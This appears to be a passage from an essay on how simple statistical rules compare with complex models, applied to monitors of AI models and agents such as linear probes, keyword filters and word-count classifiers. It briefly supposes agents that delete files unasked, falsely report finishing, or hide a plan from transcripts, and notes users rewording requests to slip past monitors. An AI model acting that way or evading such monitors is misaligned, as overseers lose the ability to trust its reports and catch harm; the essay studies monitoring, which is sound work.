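If models of judges succeed only because they are consistent, the judges' particular weights should hardly matter. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan tested this by choosing weights at random. They kept the sign of each weight, so that a higher test score always counted in an applicant's favour, but drew its size by chance. They built 10,000 such models for each of several data sets. In one, 80 students had predicted the first-year grades of 90 psychology graduate students at the University of Illinois from ten facts, such as test scores and ratings by peers. Another was the set of psychiatric patients that Goldberg used. The correlations with the outcomes were:

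| | Illinois grades | Psychosis or neurosis |
|---|---|---|
| Average judge | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Average model of a judge | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Average model with random weights | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Equal weights | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| Fitted weights, tested on new cases | 0.57 | 0.46 |

Random weights did about as well as the judges' own. The judges' useful contribution was therefore knowing whether each fact should raise or lower the prediction, and applying equal weights made better use of that knowledge than the judges did.

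Adding up weak signs works because their errors partly cancel. Take *M* standardised predictors that correlate with the outcome at *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on, and with one another at *r̄* on average. The correlation of their plain sum with the outcome is

(*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₘ) / √(*M* + *M*(*M* − 1)*r̄*)

If three standardized predictors each correlate at 0.3 with the outcome and at 0.2 with one another, their sum correlates with the outcome at 0.9 / √4.2, or 0.44, so it predicts considerably better than any one of them alone.

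The exact weights matter little as long as their signs are right. Dawes gives the example of two uncorrelated predictors, *X* and *Y*. The sums *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* weight them in opposite ways, yet correlate at 0.80. If *X* and *Y* themselves correlate at 0.5, the sums correlate at 0.93. Trying to find the best weights therefore gains little, and it can make predictions worse, because weights fitted to a small sample also reflect chance variation in that sample.

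Dawes's rule of thumb is that fitted weights need 15 to 20 cases per predictor to predict new cases better than equal weights do. Both columns of the table fit this rule. Equal weights predicted better in the Illinois study, which had nine students per predictor, while fitted weights predicted better in the psychiatric study, which had 78 patients per predictor. The exact threshold depends on how predictable the outcome is and how the predictors correlate with one another.

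Equal weights also can't make up for a poor choice of predictors. Weighting all 11 scales of the psychiatric questionnaire equally gave 0.34, while Goldberg's sum of five well-chosen scales gave 0.44.

The theory also requires what Dawes calls conditional monotonicity, which means that a higher value of each predictor must point towards the same outcome whatever the values of the others. Grades and test scores meet this condition well enough, but signs of misbehaviour by an AI agent may not. If a user asked only for a summary of some files, deleting them is a warning sign. If the user asked the agent to delete the files and it reports that it has finished, the warning sign is that the files are still there. No single weight for "the agent deleted files" is right in both cases. A better predictor would be whether the agent's actions match the request and its own report. That predictor meets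 the condition, but most of the difficulty is in working out its value for every transcript, and Dawes's rules left that work to people.

A linear probe is a weighted sum, but it can't use the equal weights that Dawes defended, because nobody knows in advance whether each activation should raise or lower the score. His rule of thumb would require about 80,000 to 108,000 labelled texts for a probe with 5,376 weights. Modern methods limit the damage from fitting many weights to few cases by shrinking the weights, usually towards zero. *The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature* (2019) connects shrinkage to unit weighting by showing how to shrink the weights towards equality instead. A strong enough penalty produces unit weighting, and no penalty produces ordinary regression. A probe can therefore work well with far fewer cases than the rule of thumb requires, but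 the evidence for that has to come from tests of probes.

### The cost of simplifying

Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017), in *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, calculated how much accuracy a rule loses when its maker drops predictors and rounds the weights. They assume that the full model's scores form two bell curves of equal width, one for each class, and that simplifying adds random, bell-shaped errors to the scores. If γ is the variance of those errors divided by the variance of the scores within each class, then

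AUROC of the simple rule = Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUROC of the full model) / √(1 + γ))

where Φ turns a distance in standard deviations into a probability under the bell curve. With a full-model AUROC of 0.90 and a γ of 0.5, the simple rule's AUROC is 0.85.

Jung and colleagues then built checklists for 22 public data sets, such as records of tumour cells and credit applications. Each checklist used at most five features, with whole-number weights from −3 to 3. The average γ was 0.22, and the average AUROC was 0.87. Logistic regression, a standard weighted-sum method, did about as well using all the features, 38 on average. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, reached 0.92. The researchers included only problems that a person could plausibly learn to solve from the given features, and excluded image recognition. Long transcripts of an agent's work may be more like images than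 credit applications.

When a monitor must rarely raise a false alarm, a small drop in AUROC can also mean a large drop in the share of harmful cases it catches. Under the same bell-curve assumptions, a full model with an AUROC of 0.90 catches about 30% of harmful cases at a false alarm rate of 1%. The simplified rule, with an AUROC of 0.85, catches about 20%, or about a third fewer.

### Scoring by averages

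Statistical rules may have an advantage partly because of how researchers score predictions. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that once everyone agrees to judge predictions by their average success, statistical rules win almost by definition.

The derivation begins with a penalty *S*(*p*, *y*) for predicting *p* when the outcome is *y*, where *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Cases with the same recorded data *x* must receive the same prediction, *p*ₓ, so one can sort all *N* cases into groups with identical data. If a group has *n*ₓ cases, and the event happens in a share *q*ₓ of them, the average penalty over all cases is

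Σₓ (*n*ₓ / *N*) · [*q*ₓ · *S*(*p*ₓ, 1) + (1 − *q*ₓ) · *S*(*p*ₓ, 0)]

The best prediction for each group is the *p*ₓ that minimizes the expression in square brackets. Apart from the penalty, that expression contains only *q*ₓ, the rate of the event in the group. Insight into an individual case can improve the prediction only if it is added to the data.

A common penalty is the Brier score, (*p* − *y*)². Suppose that 30 of 100 messages with the same data are harmful. Predicting 0.3 for all of them gives an average penalty of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. Predicting 0.1 or 0.5 gives 0.25. The group's rate is always the best prediction under this score.

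Nobody knows these rates beforehand, so a forecaster estimates them from past cases. Recht therefore adds three conditions: there are few possible outcomes, the data are machine-readable, and the future resembles the past. Meehl considered clinical expertise indispensable for open-ended questions. Recht's conditions fit the question "Does this message ask for malware?" but not "What is this agent trying to achieve?"

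"Almost by definition" is too strong for the studies themselves. The derivation identifies the best prediction in hindsight, but a rule fitted to a few past cases may estimate the rates badly. Burgess had records of 3,000 parolees, and his 21 yes-or-no facts about them allow more than two million combinations. If he had made each combination a separate group, nearly all the groups would have been empty. His checklist instead grouped the men by their totals, which left at most 22 groups. An expert with a better idea of which men belonged together could in principle have beaten it.

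The argument also doesn't favour simple rules over complicated ones. The rates *q*ₓ can depend on the data in any way, and a large neural network trained to minimise its average error also estimates them. Recht counts modern AI among the statistical methods. The derivation therefore supports statistical prediction over intuition, but it gives no reason to prefer a linear probe to a language-model monitor, or the reverse.

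Average accuracy also counts a catastrophic mistake the same as a harmless one. Suppose one monitor makes 1,000 harmless mistakes in a million cases, while another makes ten, one of which lets a disaster through. The second is far more accurate. A developer can correct for this by giving a missed disaster a much larger penalty, but must then estimate the rate of something that may never have happened. If 10,000 similar cases have passed without a disaster, the usual 95% upper bound on the true rate is still about three in 10,000. If a disaster is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, flagging such cases is worthwhile whenever the rate is above about one in 10,000, and the record doesn't settle whether it is.

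Recht also worries that people affected by a decision care more about their own case than about the average. He adds that statistical rules go out of date. Technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems for this reason, but some medical risk assessments stay the same for decades even though they become ineffective within years.

### Changed conditions

When conditions change, a simple rule may lose less accuracy than a complicated one. Lin, Hou and colleagues proved this for a special case in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (2026). They use "environment" to mean any set of conditions that can affect the data, such as a hospital, a period or a way of recording information. Their linear predictor is a weighted sum, and their flexible predictor adds to that sum a non-linear pattern learned in the first environment.

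Suppose this extra pattern raises the prediction by 10 points in half the cases and lowers it by 10 in the other half. If the pattern keeps only 30% of its strength in the new environment, the right adjustment is 3 points up or down. The linear predictor makes no adjustment and is off by 3, while the flexible predictor still adjusts by 10 and is off by 7. The linear predictor wins, with a mean squared error of 9 against 49. If the pattern keeps 80% of its strength, the right adjustment is 8 points, so the linear predictor is off by 8 and the flexible one by 2. The flexible predictor then wins, with a mean squared error of 4 against 64.

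The general proof follows the same steps. Write the best possible prediction in the first environment as *ℓ* + *g*ₛ and in the second as *ℓ* + *g*ₜ, where *ℓ* is the shared linear part and the *g*'s are the non-linear parts. The flexible predictor uses *ℓ* + *g*ₛ in both environments, and the linear one uses *ℓ*. In the new environment the linear predictor misses *g*ₜ, and the flexible predictor is off by *g*ₜ − *g*ₛ. Unpredictable noise adds the same amount to both errors, so it cancels when one subtracts the linear predictor's mean squared error from the flexible predictor's:

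average of (*g*ₜ − *g*ₛ)² − average of *g*ₜ² = average of *g*ₛ² − 2 × average of *g*ₛ*g*ₜ

Let the carry-over *A* be the average of *g*ₛ*g*ₜ divided by the average of *g*ₛ². The difference is then (1 − 2*A*) times the average of *g*ₛ². When *A* is below one half, the difference is positive and the linear predictor does better. The factor 1 − 2*A* is 0.4 when *A* is 0.3 and −0.6 when *A* is 0.8, which matches the differences of 40 and −60 in the example.

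The proof assumes that the inputs have the same distribution in both environments, the linear part is identical, the non-linear parts contain no linear component, and the noise averages zero for any given inputs. It also assumes that both predictors are learned without error. If they are learned from limited data, the flexible one usually has the larger estimation error, which moves the threshold in favour of the linear one. For example, if estimation adds 30 to the flexible predictor's squared error and 10 to the linear predictor's, and the average of *g*ₛ² is 100, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.6. This extension requires further assumptions about the errors, and Lin and colleagues call those assumptions strong.

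Lin and colleagues point to unrecorded factors to explain why the non-linear part would be less stable. A hospital's test results are an indirect measure of a patient's health, and another hospital may record the same state of health differently. A complicated pattern among the results may then lose its meaning. Imprecise measurement also makes non-linear relationships harder to detect. If a hidden state and its measurement both follow bell curves and correlate at 0.6, a linear effect of the hidden state keeps 60% of its size in the measured data, a quadratic effect 36% and a cubic effect 22%. But Lin and colleagues stress that imprecise measurement weakens non-linear relationships without making them linear, and that many non-linear relationships are stable. In those cases a linear model predicts worse.

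They also warn that a linear model fails too when the linear relationship is unstable. Suppose most of the harmful requests in a monitor's training data came from one internet forum where people write in lower case. A linear monitor could learn to add points for lower-case text. Those points would be wrong for requests from elsewhere, and the rule's simplicity would not prevent the error. If the true relationship between inputs and outcome is curved, the best straight line can also change when the inputs cover a different range, even if the relationship itself stays the same.

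The proposition from Lin and colleagues gives no general reason to expect linear probes to keep working when the kind of text changes, and in some tests probes have failed badly. Lin and colleagues define "linear" relative to a fixed set of inputs. A probe is linear in the watched model's activations, but the activations are themselves a very complicated function of the text. The probe can therefore use any accidental pattern that the model has already turned into an activation as a simple linear cue. Lin and colleagues also limit the proposition to numerical predictions under squared error, and say that classification and rare but severe failures need a separate analysis.

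### Base rates

Rare events cause trouble for every monitor, simple or complex. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, argued that a psychological test is efficient only if it allows more correct decisions than the base rate alone would. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, Meehl and Rosen had noticed that their colleagues tended to confuse the chance that a patient with a disorder shows a certain sign with the chance that a patient with the sign has the disorder. The corresponding mistake with a monitor is to read the share of problems it catches as the share of its flags that are correct.

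If *b* is the base rate, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then

share of flags that are correct = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Take a million exchanges with an AI model, of which 100 are harmful, and a monitor with a catch rate of 50%:

| | False alarm rate 1% | False alarm rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges flagged | 50 | 50 |
| Harmless exchanges flagged | 9,999 | about 100 |
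| Share of flags that are correct | 0.5% | 33% |
| Misses and false alarms together | 10,049 | about 150 |

At the higher false alarm rate, a reviewer would read about 200 harmless exchanges for each harmful one. Catching every harmful exchange would only halve that number, while lowering the false alarm rate to 0.01% would cut it to two.

Neither monitor passes Meehl and Rosen's test if every error counts the same, because never flagging anything would produce only 100 errors. But a missed attack is usually much worse than a wasted review. The first monitor is worth using if catching one harmful exchange justifies about 200 false alarms, and the second if it justifies two.

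A developer can't move from the first column to the second by raising the threshold, because that would also lower the catch rate. If scores follow the bell curves that Jung and colleagues assume, a monitor needs an AUROC of about 0.95 to catch half the harmful cases at a 1% false alarm rate. At a 0.01% rate, it needs about 0.996. The lower rate is also hard to verify. On a test set of 10,000 harmless exchanges, a monitor with a true false alarm rate of 0.01% would raise one false alarm on average, but often none or two. A developer needs hundreds of thousands of harmless examples to measure such a rate with any precision.

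### Conditions for the old result

The success of simple rules against expert judges is a guide to monitoring only as far as the monitoring task meets these conditions:

1. The inputs are codable. Someone can reduce each case to a fixed set of measurements that each point one way. A count of failed login attempts may qualify, but whether an agent did what its user meant is hard to reduce to such measurements.
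2. There are few possible outcomes. A monitor that sorts requests into harmful and harmless meets this condition. An investigator who must explain what a group of agents did over several days has no such short list of answers.
3. People can find out the right answers. Developers can plant harmful examples and count how many the monitor catches, but they can plant only the kinds of harm they have thought of.
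4. Average performance is what matters. This is reasonable for spam, and for estimating how often a model cheats on its tasks. It is not reasonable where one miss could be a disaster.
5. The relationship between inputs and outcome is stable. A new version of the watched model computes different activations, so a probe may need new weights even if users behave exactly as before.
6. Nobody adapts to the rule. Once people reword harmful requests to get past the monitor, the past rates no longer apply.

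## Simple and complex models in medicine and social prediction

A developer choosing a monitor usually has to decide between a simple model and a complex one, rather than between a rule and a human expert. The expert studies did not compare simple models with complex ones. Researchers in medicine and social science have done so many times, because they often have the same records on thousands of people and can find out later what happened to them.

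### Clinical prediction

The usual simple model in medicine is logistic regression, which has the same form as a linear probe but uses facts about a patient, such as age and blood pressure. *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019) covered 71 studies from 2016 and 2017 that compared logistic regression with machine learning. It defined machine learning as methods, such as random forests and neural networks, that automatically find curved relationships and combined effects. The median study had 1,250 patients and 19 candidate predictors.

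The reviewers found 282 comparisons of AUROC and checked each for five possible sources of bias. The most common was a faulty or unclear test of accuracy. The other four were differences in how the researchers had treated the two methods, for example by giving them different predictors. Machine learning had no average advantage in the comparisons that passed all five checks:

| Comparisons | Number | Average advantage of machine learning, in logit(AUROC) | Equivalent AUROC if regression scores 0.75 |
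|---|---|---|---|
| All | 282 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| Low risk of bias | 145 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| High risk of bias | 137 | 0.34 | 0.81 |

The logit of an AUROC is the natural logarithm of AUROC / (1 − AUROC). It stretches the scale near 1, where small improvements are hard to achieve.

In some studies, researchers tuned their models or chose predictors using all the patients, including those later used for testing. A flexible model can benefit more from this leak than a weighted sum can, which would explain the pattern in the table. The review can't confirm this, because the high-risk group also includes studies that were merely unclear about their methods.

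An average difference of zero also does not rule out real differences. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.18 to 0.18, so if regression scores 0.75, machine learning's average could be anywhere from 0.71 to 0.78. Single decision trees did worse than the other machine-learning methods and pulled the average down. The neural networks were small even for their time, with only one hidden layer in 22 of the 26 studies that used them. The reviewers also excluded models that made predictions from images or signals.

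Later work on patient records has reached similar conclusions. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling*, describe the gains from complex models on such records as inconsistent. They attribute this to the data, because clinical samples are often small, the measurements are noisy, and doctors have already narrowed the predictors to a few with nearly linear effects. They cite a study in which a random forest could need more than 20 times as many patients with the outcome for each predictor as logistic regression.

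Complex models may also vary more in quality. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* covers models that predict which stroke patients will not benefit from having a clot removed. Regression models had an average AUROC of 0.83 (range 0.78 to 0.87), while machine-learning models averaged 0.81 (range 0.65 to 0.98). A hospital that picked one of the complex models at random would take a bigger risk, although some of the very high scores probably reflect small samples.

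Simple models don't always do best on tabular data. Random forests did better than logistic regression on the public data sets that Jung and colleagues used. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, trained a neural network on millions of artificial tables and applied it to real ones. It beat all earlier methods in their tests on data sets with up to 10,000 rows. The clinical result is therefore evidence about small, noisy sets of well-chosen predictors and may not hold for every table.

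### Bail and life outcomes

Jung and colleagues also built a rule for a decision that American judges make every day: whether to release a defendant before trial without bail. The rule adds points for age and for past failures to appear in court:

| Age | Points | Past failures to appear | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 21–25 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 26–30 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 31–50 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
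| 51 or over | 0 | 4 or more | 10 |

If the cut-off is 10.5, a 35-year-old who has missed court twice scores 10 and is released without bail, while a 19-year-old who has missed court once scores 14 and must post bail. In data from 165,000 cases, this rule performed almost identically to a random forest with 64 features. Judges had released 69% of defendants without bail, and 13.3% of all defendants failed to appear. Jung and colleagues estimate that the rule would release 84%, with 13.6% failing to appear.

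The last figure is an estimate because nobody knows what a defendant would have done under a different decision. Jung and colleagues estimated this with a statistical model, assuming that judges had no relevant information beyond the records. They tested how much their results depended on this assumption and found them robust.

The largest test of simple against complex models in social science was the Fragile Families Challenge, described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020). The organisers gave researchers data on 4,242 American families with a child born around 2000, including 12,942 variables for each family from interviews, tests and home visits between the child's birth and age nine. The researchers had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family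 had been evicted. They received the outcomes for half of the families and could use any method. The organisers then scored the predictions of 160 teams on families whose outcomes no team had seen.

The score was

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of always predicting the training average)

so 0 means no better than guessing the average and 1 means perfect. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A regression with four variables did only slightly worse than the best entries and better than many of the others. An expert had picked those four: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it.

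The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. For eviction, layoffs and job training, the errors were small for families that didn't experience the event and large for those that did. Only about 6% of families in the training data had been evicted, so a model could do reasonably well on average by giving nearly everyone a low probability.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, explain the low scores by splitting the error in two:

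expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error comes from differences in outcome between people whose recorded data are identical. No model can remove it without more information about each person. Learning error is the gap between a model's prediction and the true average outcome for people with the same recorded data, and a better method or a larger sample can reduce it.

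The researchers interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the data had left out. One boy, given the pseudonym Charles, was predicted to have a grade average of 3.15 but had 1.75. He had spent that term taking online classes in the basement, where he often played video games. His grades recovered when his mother made him work upstairs. The predictions used data recorded by age nine, which could not have revealed this.

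More variables would reduce irreducible error but make learning harder. Even if each of the 12,942 variables had only two values, there would be 2¹²⁹⁴² possible combinations, and the teams had 2,121 children's grades to learn from.

The near-tie in the Challenge therefore suggests that neither kind of model had much useful information, and it is weak evidence that simple models would match complex ones on an easier task. Monitoring for misuse may be such a task, because a request for malware contains what the monitor has to detect, whereas a nine-year-old's records do not contain the child's grades at 15. A complex model that reads the request better could therefore have a larger advantage than it had in the Challenge. An AI agent's hidden plan may be more like Charles's basement, since no monitor can detect the plan from a transcript that shows no trace of it.

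### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used people's searches to estimate the share of American doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. Its original 2008 model used 45 search queries that had tracked official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The CDC publishes those figures six days after each week ends, while Google's estimate was available immediately.

In February 2013, *Nature* reported that Google's flu estimates were more than double the CDC's figures. In *The Parable of Google Flu*, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) recount this episode and judge the large errors mostly avoidable. Their follow-up, *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, describes how the errors varied with the season and how one week's error helped to predict the next.

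Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) tested a simple rule that predicts this week's share of visits that are for flu will equal the share in the most recent week. It was more accurate than Google Flu Trends. The Living Library's *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data*, a repost of an article by one of the researchers, puts Google's average error at 0.38 percentage points between March 2007 and August 2015, when flu accounted for 1.8% of visits on average. The simple rule works because flu rates usually change little from one week to the next, and because each prediction uses only the latest figure, so errors do not build up.

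Google's estimates did contain useful information, although this comparison has become a standard argument for simplicity. In *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, Kandula and Shaman (2019) point out that the CDC's first figures are provisional because some clinics report late, which most earlier studies had ignored. Against the final figures, Google's mean squared error was about 2.5 times that of the provisional figures, excluding the exceptionally bad 2012–13 season.

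They then corrected Google's estimates with a random forest that also used the recent official figures. This cut the squared error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13. The corrected estimates were more accurate than the CDC's provisional figures, and adding them to a standard forecasting model improved forecasts up to four weeks ahead in nearly every region.

The best predictor in this case was thus a complex one with regular feedback. The CDC's figures let Kandula and Shaman correct Google's errors every week. Both the simple rule and the correction needed this record of actual outcomes, which developers who monitor AI agents often lack.

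### Images and text

Complex models are much more accurate than simple ones when the inputs are raw images. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) compared several methods of reading handwritten digits. A linear classifier, which adds up weighted pixel brightnesses, misread 12% of the test digits, while a neural network with several layers misread about 1%.

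The difference lies in whether an input's meaning depends on the other inputs. "Two past failures to appear" in a bail record points the same way whatever the values of the other inputs, which is the condition Dawes set. A dark pixel near the middle of an image could belong to a 3, an 8 or a badly centred 1, depending on the pixels around it, so it fails that condition. The people who filled in the court record had already turned messy events into a few meaningful facts, but nobody has done this for the pixels.

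Text has the same difficulty. The sentences "The agent deleted the logs and kept the backup" and "The agent deleted the backup and kept the logs" contain the same words, so a predictor that uses only word counts gives them the same score. Hu and colleagues accept that machine learning is clearly superior for classifying clinical text and images, though they doubt its advantage on tabular data.

Text can also contain information about people that a survey misses. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports predictions from essays by people born in Britain in 1958. These predictions were about as accurate as those from genetic data or expert assessments, or more accurate. The study doesn't show how much of this accuracy a word count could have matched, but it suggests that the poor results of the Fragile Families Challenge don't set a limit on how well life outcomes can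 be predicted from every kind of data.

AI monitors check text, such as transcripts and requests, so this evidence favours complex monitors more than the clinical studies favour simple ones. Linear probes are themselves simple, but they rely on the complex model they monitor to process the text first. Similarly, a typical image-recognition network ends with a weighted sum, which works because earlier layers have turned the pixels into more useful quantities.

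### How predictors age

A model that was accurate in its makers' tests may not stay accurate. Google revised its flu model in 2009, 2013 and 2014. The original version missed the first wave of swine flu in spring 2009, after the normal flu season had ended. Flu had been so rare in summer that official monitoring used to stop from week 21 to week 39 (Doornik, 2009).

Vela and colleagues (2022) measured ageing more systematically in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*. They trained four kinds of model, from linear models to neural networks, on each of 32 data sets from healthcare, transport, finance and weather, then tested them on data from progressively later dates. Accuracy declined over time in 91% of the combinations of model and data set. Some models declined gradually, while others worked well for a long time and then failed suddenly. Linear models also declined, which fits the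 finding by Lin and colleagues that a linear model keeps its advantage in new conditions only if the linear part of the relationship is stable.

Moving a model to a new place can reduce its accuracy as much as the passage of time can. The Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used, warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It is a form of logistic regression, but its maker, the software company Epic, kept the details private. Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) reports an AUROC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan.

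At the alert threshold they studied, the results were:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |

The model, a weighted sum, had passed its maker's tests and gone into wide use. In one hospital, it caught 33% of the sepsis cases at a false alarm rate of 17%, and about one alert in eight was correct. Its simplicity did not prevent these errors, and researchers found them by testing the model on local patients whose outcomes they knew.

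### The case for interpretable models

A simple model that is no more accurate than a complex one may still be safer to use because people can see how it works. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case for this view. Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. The Epic model is the second kind.

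Rudin denies that people must usually give up accuracy to get a model they can understand. Rudin limits this claim to structured data with meaningful features, such as criminal records. For example, American courts use a commercial tool called COMPAS to predict whether a person will be arrested again. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, but Rudin reports that a list of three rules about age and past crimes predicts new arrests equally well.

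Longer lists of inputs are also more likely to contain mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, the chance that a form with 130 entries has at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. For a form with three entries, it is about 3%.

Understanding a model can also help people improve it. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records, some of which went back to the 1890s. The performance of different algorithms on the same data differed by at most 1%. The larger gains came when the team looked at how a model reached its predictions, found mistakes in the data and corrected them.

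Many developers keep the black box and add a second model to explain its output. Rudin objects that such an explanation can't be entirely faithful, because if it were, it could replace the original. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong about the other 10%, and users can't tell which cases those are. Even perfect agreement would not show that the two models work the same way. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

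This objection applies to language-model monitors that write a reason next to each suspicion score, because the reason may sound convincing without describing what produced the score. Rudin's argument best supports using written rules and short checklists. It gives little support to linear probes, whose inputs have no names. Rudin concedes that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, but argues that developers can build some interpretability into those models without losing accuracy.

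### Catching a model's mistakes

Rudin's argument assumes that people who can see how a model works will be better at using it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, whom they recruited online. The participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Some saw only its predictions, and others also saw its formula. The simplest version was

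price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Another version of the model used eight features but gave the same rounded predictions for nearly all the apartments, so any difference between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they didn't follow its predictions more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. Following the model more closely would have made them more accurate, because its predictions for ordinary apartments were better than its users' own.

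The researchers also included apartments on which the model was badly wrong. One had a single bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, and the formula priced it at $1,516,000 because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom. A user who noticed the odd layout should have gone well below that figure. The table gives the effect of showing the formula, in standard deviations calculated from the reported test statistics:

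| Experiment | People | Design | Effect of showing the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Estimates 0.19 closer to the mistake |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth | Estimates 0.34 closer to the mistake |
| 3 | 1,000 | People first estimated every price without the model | No significant difference |
| 4, no warning | 397 | Two-feature model only | Estimates 0.37 closer to the mistake |
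| 4, with warning | 403 | A message pointed out the unusual layout | No significant difference |

These effects are modest. In the first experiment the difference was about $37,000 on an apartment that the model priced at $1.5 million. For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the planned tests in the first three experiments found no significant difference in how closely people followed the model. Still, seeing the formula did not help people correct the model's mistakes in any of the experiments.

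Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment. The fourth experiment supports this, since a simple warning removed the difference. In the first two experiments, people may also have stayed close to their own guess of what the model would predict. Those who had seen the formula guessed higher, and so closer to the model's mistaken prediction.

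The participants were members of the public pricing apartments. Trained reviewers of AI transcripts might do better, and rule lists might be easier to use than formulas. The experiments also tested only whether transparency helps people catch mistakes case by case. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues themselves used transparency to predict which apartments would make the formula fail, because they could see that it put too much weight on bathrooms. Rudin's team likewise used interpretable models to find faults in the grid data. A developer could similarly inspect a written rule for gaps.

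For people who review individual cases, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding a model's workings until the user asks for them, and adding a separate model that warns of unusual cases. They also suggest that users record their own prediction before they see the model's. A company could apply this to monitoring by having reviewers judge a flagged transcript before they see its score. Reviewers would still know the transcript had been flagged, unless the company mixed in unflagged ones.

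## Written rules and word-count classifiers as monitors

Written rules and word-count classifiers are the monitors in use that most resemble the rules in the expert studies, because their inputs are words or named values.

### How they work

Take a keyword filter whose list contains only "phishing", which means tricking people into revealing passwords or card numbers:

| Request | Result |
|---|---|
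| Write a phishing email that looks as if it comes from a bank | True alarm |
| Write a poster that teaches staff to spot phishing emails | False alarm |
| Write an email from a bank asking customers to confirm their card numbers | Miss |

Adding "card numbers" to the list would catch the third request, but it would also flag ordinary questions from online shops. Filters that look for strings of letters rather than whole words make odder mistakes. In 1996, a profanity filter at the internet provider AOL stopped people in the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts, because the town's name contains an obscene word.

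A membership check tests whether a value is on a list of allowed values, and a format check tests whether it has the right form, such as eight digits for a date. Suppose a hospital's chatbot tells patients their blood type, and a membership check allows only the eight standard types, written as A+, O− and so on. The check correctly blocks a reply that gives a street address as the blood type. It wrongly blocks "O positive", because the list has only "O+". It misses a reply that gives another patient's blood type, because that type is on the list.

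The usual word-frequency classifier combines TF-IDF with logistic regression. TF-IDF gives each word in a text the value

(times the word appears in the text) × ln(number of training texts / number of training texts containing the word)

With 1,000 training texts, a word that appears in all of them has a value of ln(1,000/1,000), or zero. If "phishing" appears in ten of them, one use of it has a value of ln(1,000/10), or about 4.6. Logistic regression then turns a weighted sum of these values into a score, as a linear probe does with activations.

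Such a classifier can let through the poster request that the keyword filter flags. If "phishing" adds 2.3 to the total, that word alone gives a score of 0.91. But "poster" and "staff" might subtract 1.6 and 1.2 if they were common in harmless training texts. The total is then −0.5 and the score about 0.4, below a threshold of 0.5.

Many word-count classifiers also count pairs of neighbouring words, which distinguishes "bath bomb" from "pipe bomb" but preserves little of a sentence's structure. Pair counts barely separate the two sentences about an agent that deleted either the logs or the backup. The sentences share every pair except "logs and" and "backup and", neither of which indicates what the agent deleted.

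On some tasks, word-count classifiers do nearly as well as neural networks. *Baszta* (2026) describes a classifier that sorts Polish texts into harm categories. On texts like those in the training data, a word-count classifier (TF-IDF with logistic regression) averaged 0.868 across the categories, compared with 0.911 for a fine-tuned neural network. Much of what either method had learned did not carry over to a separate collection of texts, where their scores fell to 0.462 and 0.496. An existing Polish classifier scored 0.619 on that collection.

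*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports that TF-IDF detected toxic English comments with an AUROC of 0.904 when trained on about 5,000 labelled texts, and 0.836 when trained on 500. A probe transferred from another model without new labels reached 0.952. The probe's lead over TF-IDF was wider, at 13 points, for telling positive from negative opinions. Insults are often recognisable from single words, but the meaning of "not bad at all" depends on how the words combine.

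### A 20-line check against nine language models

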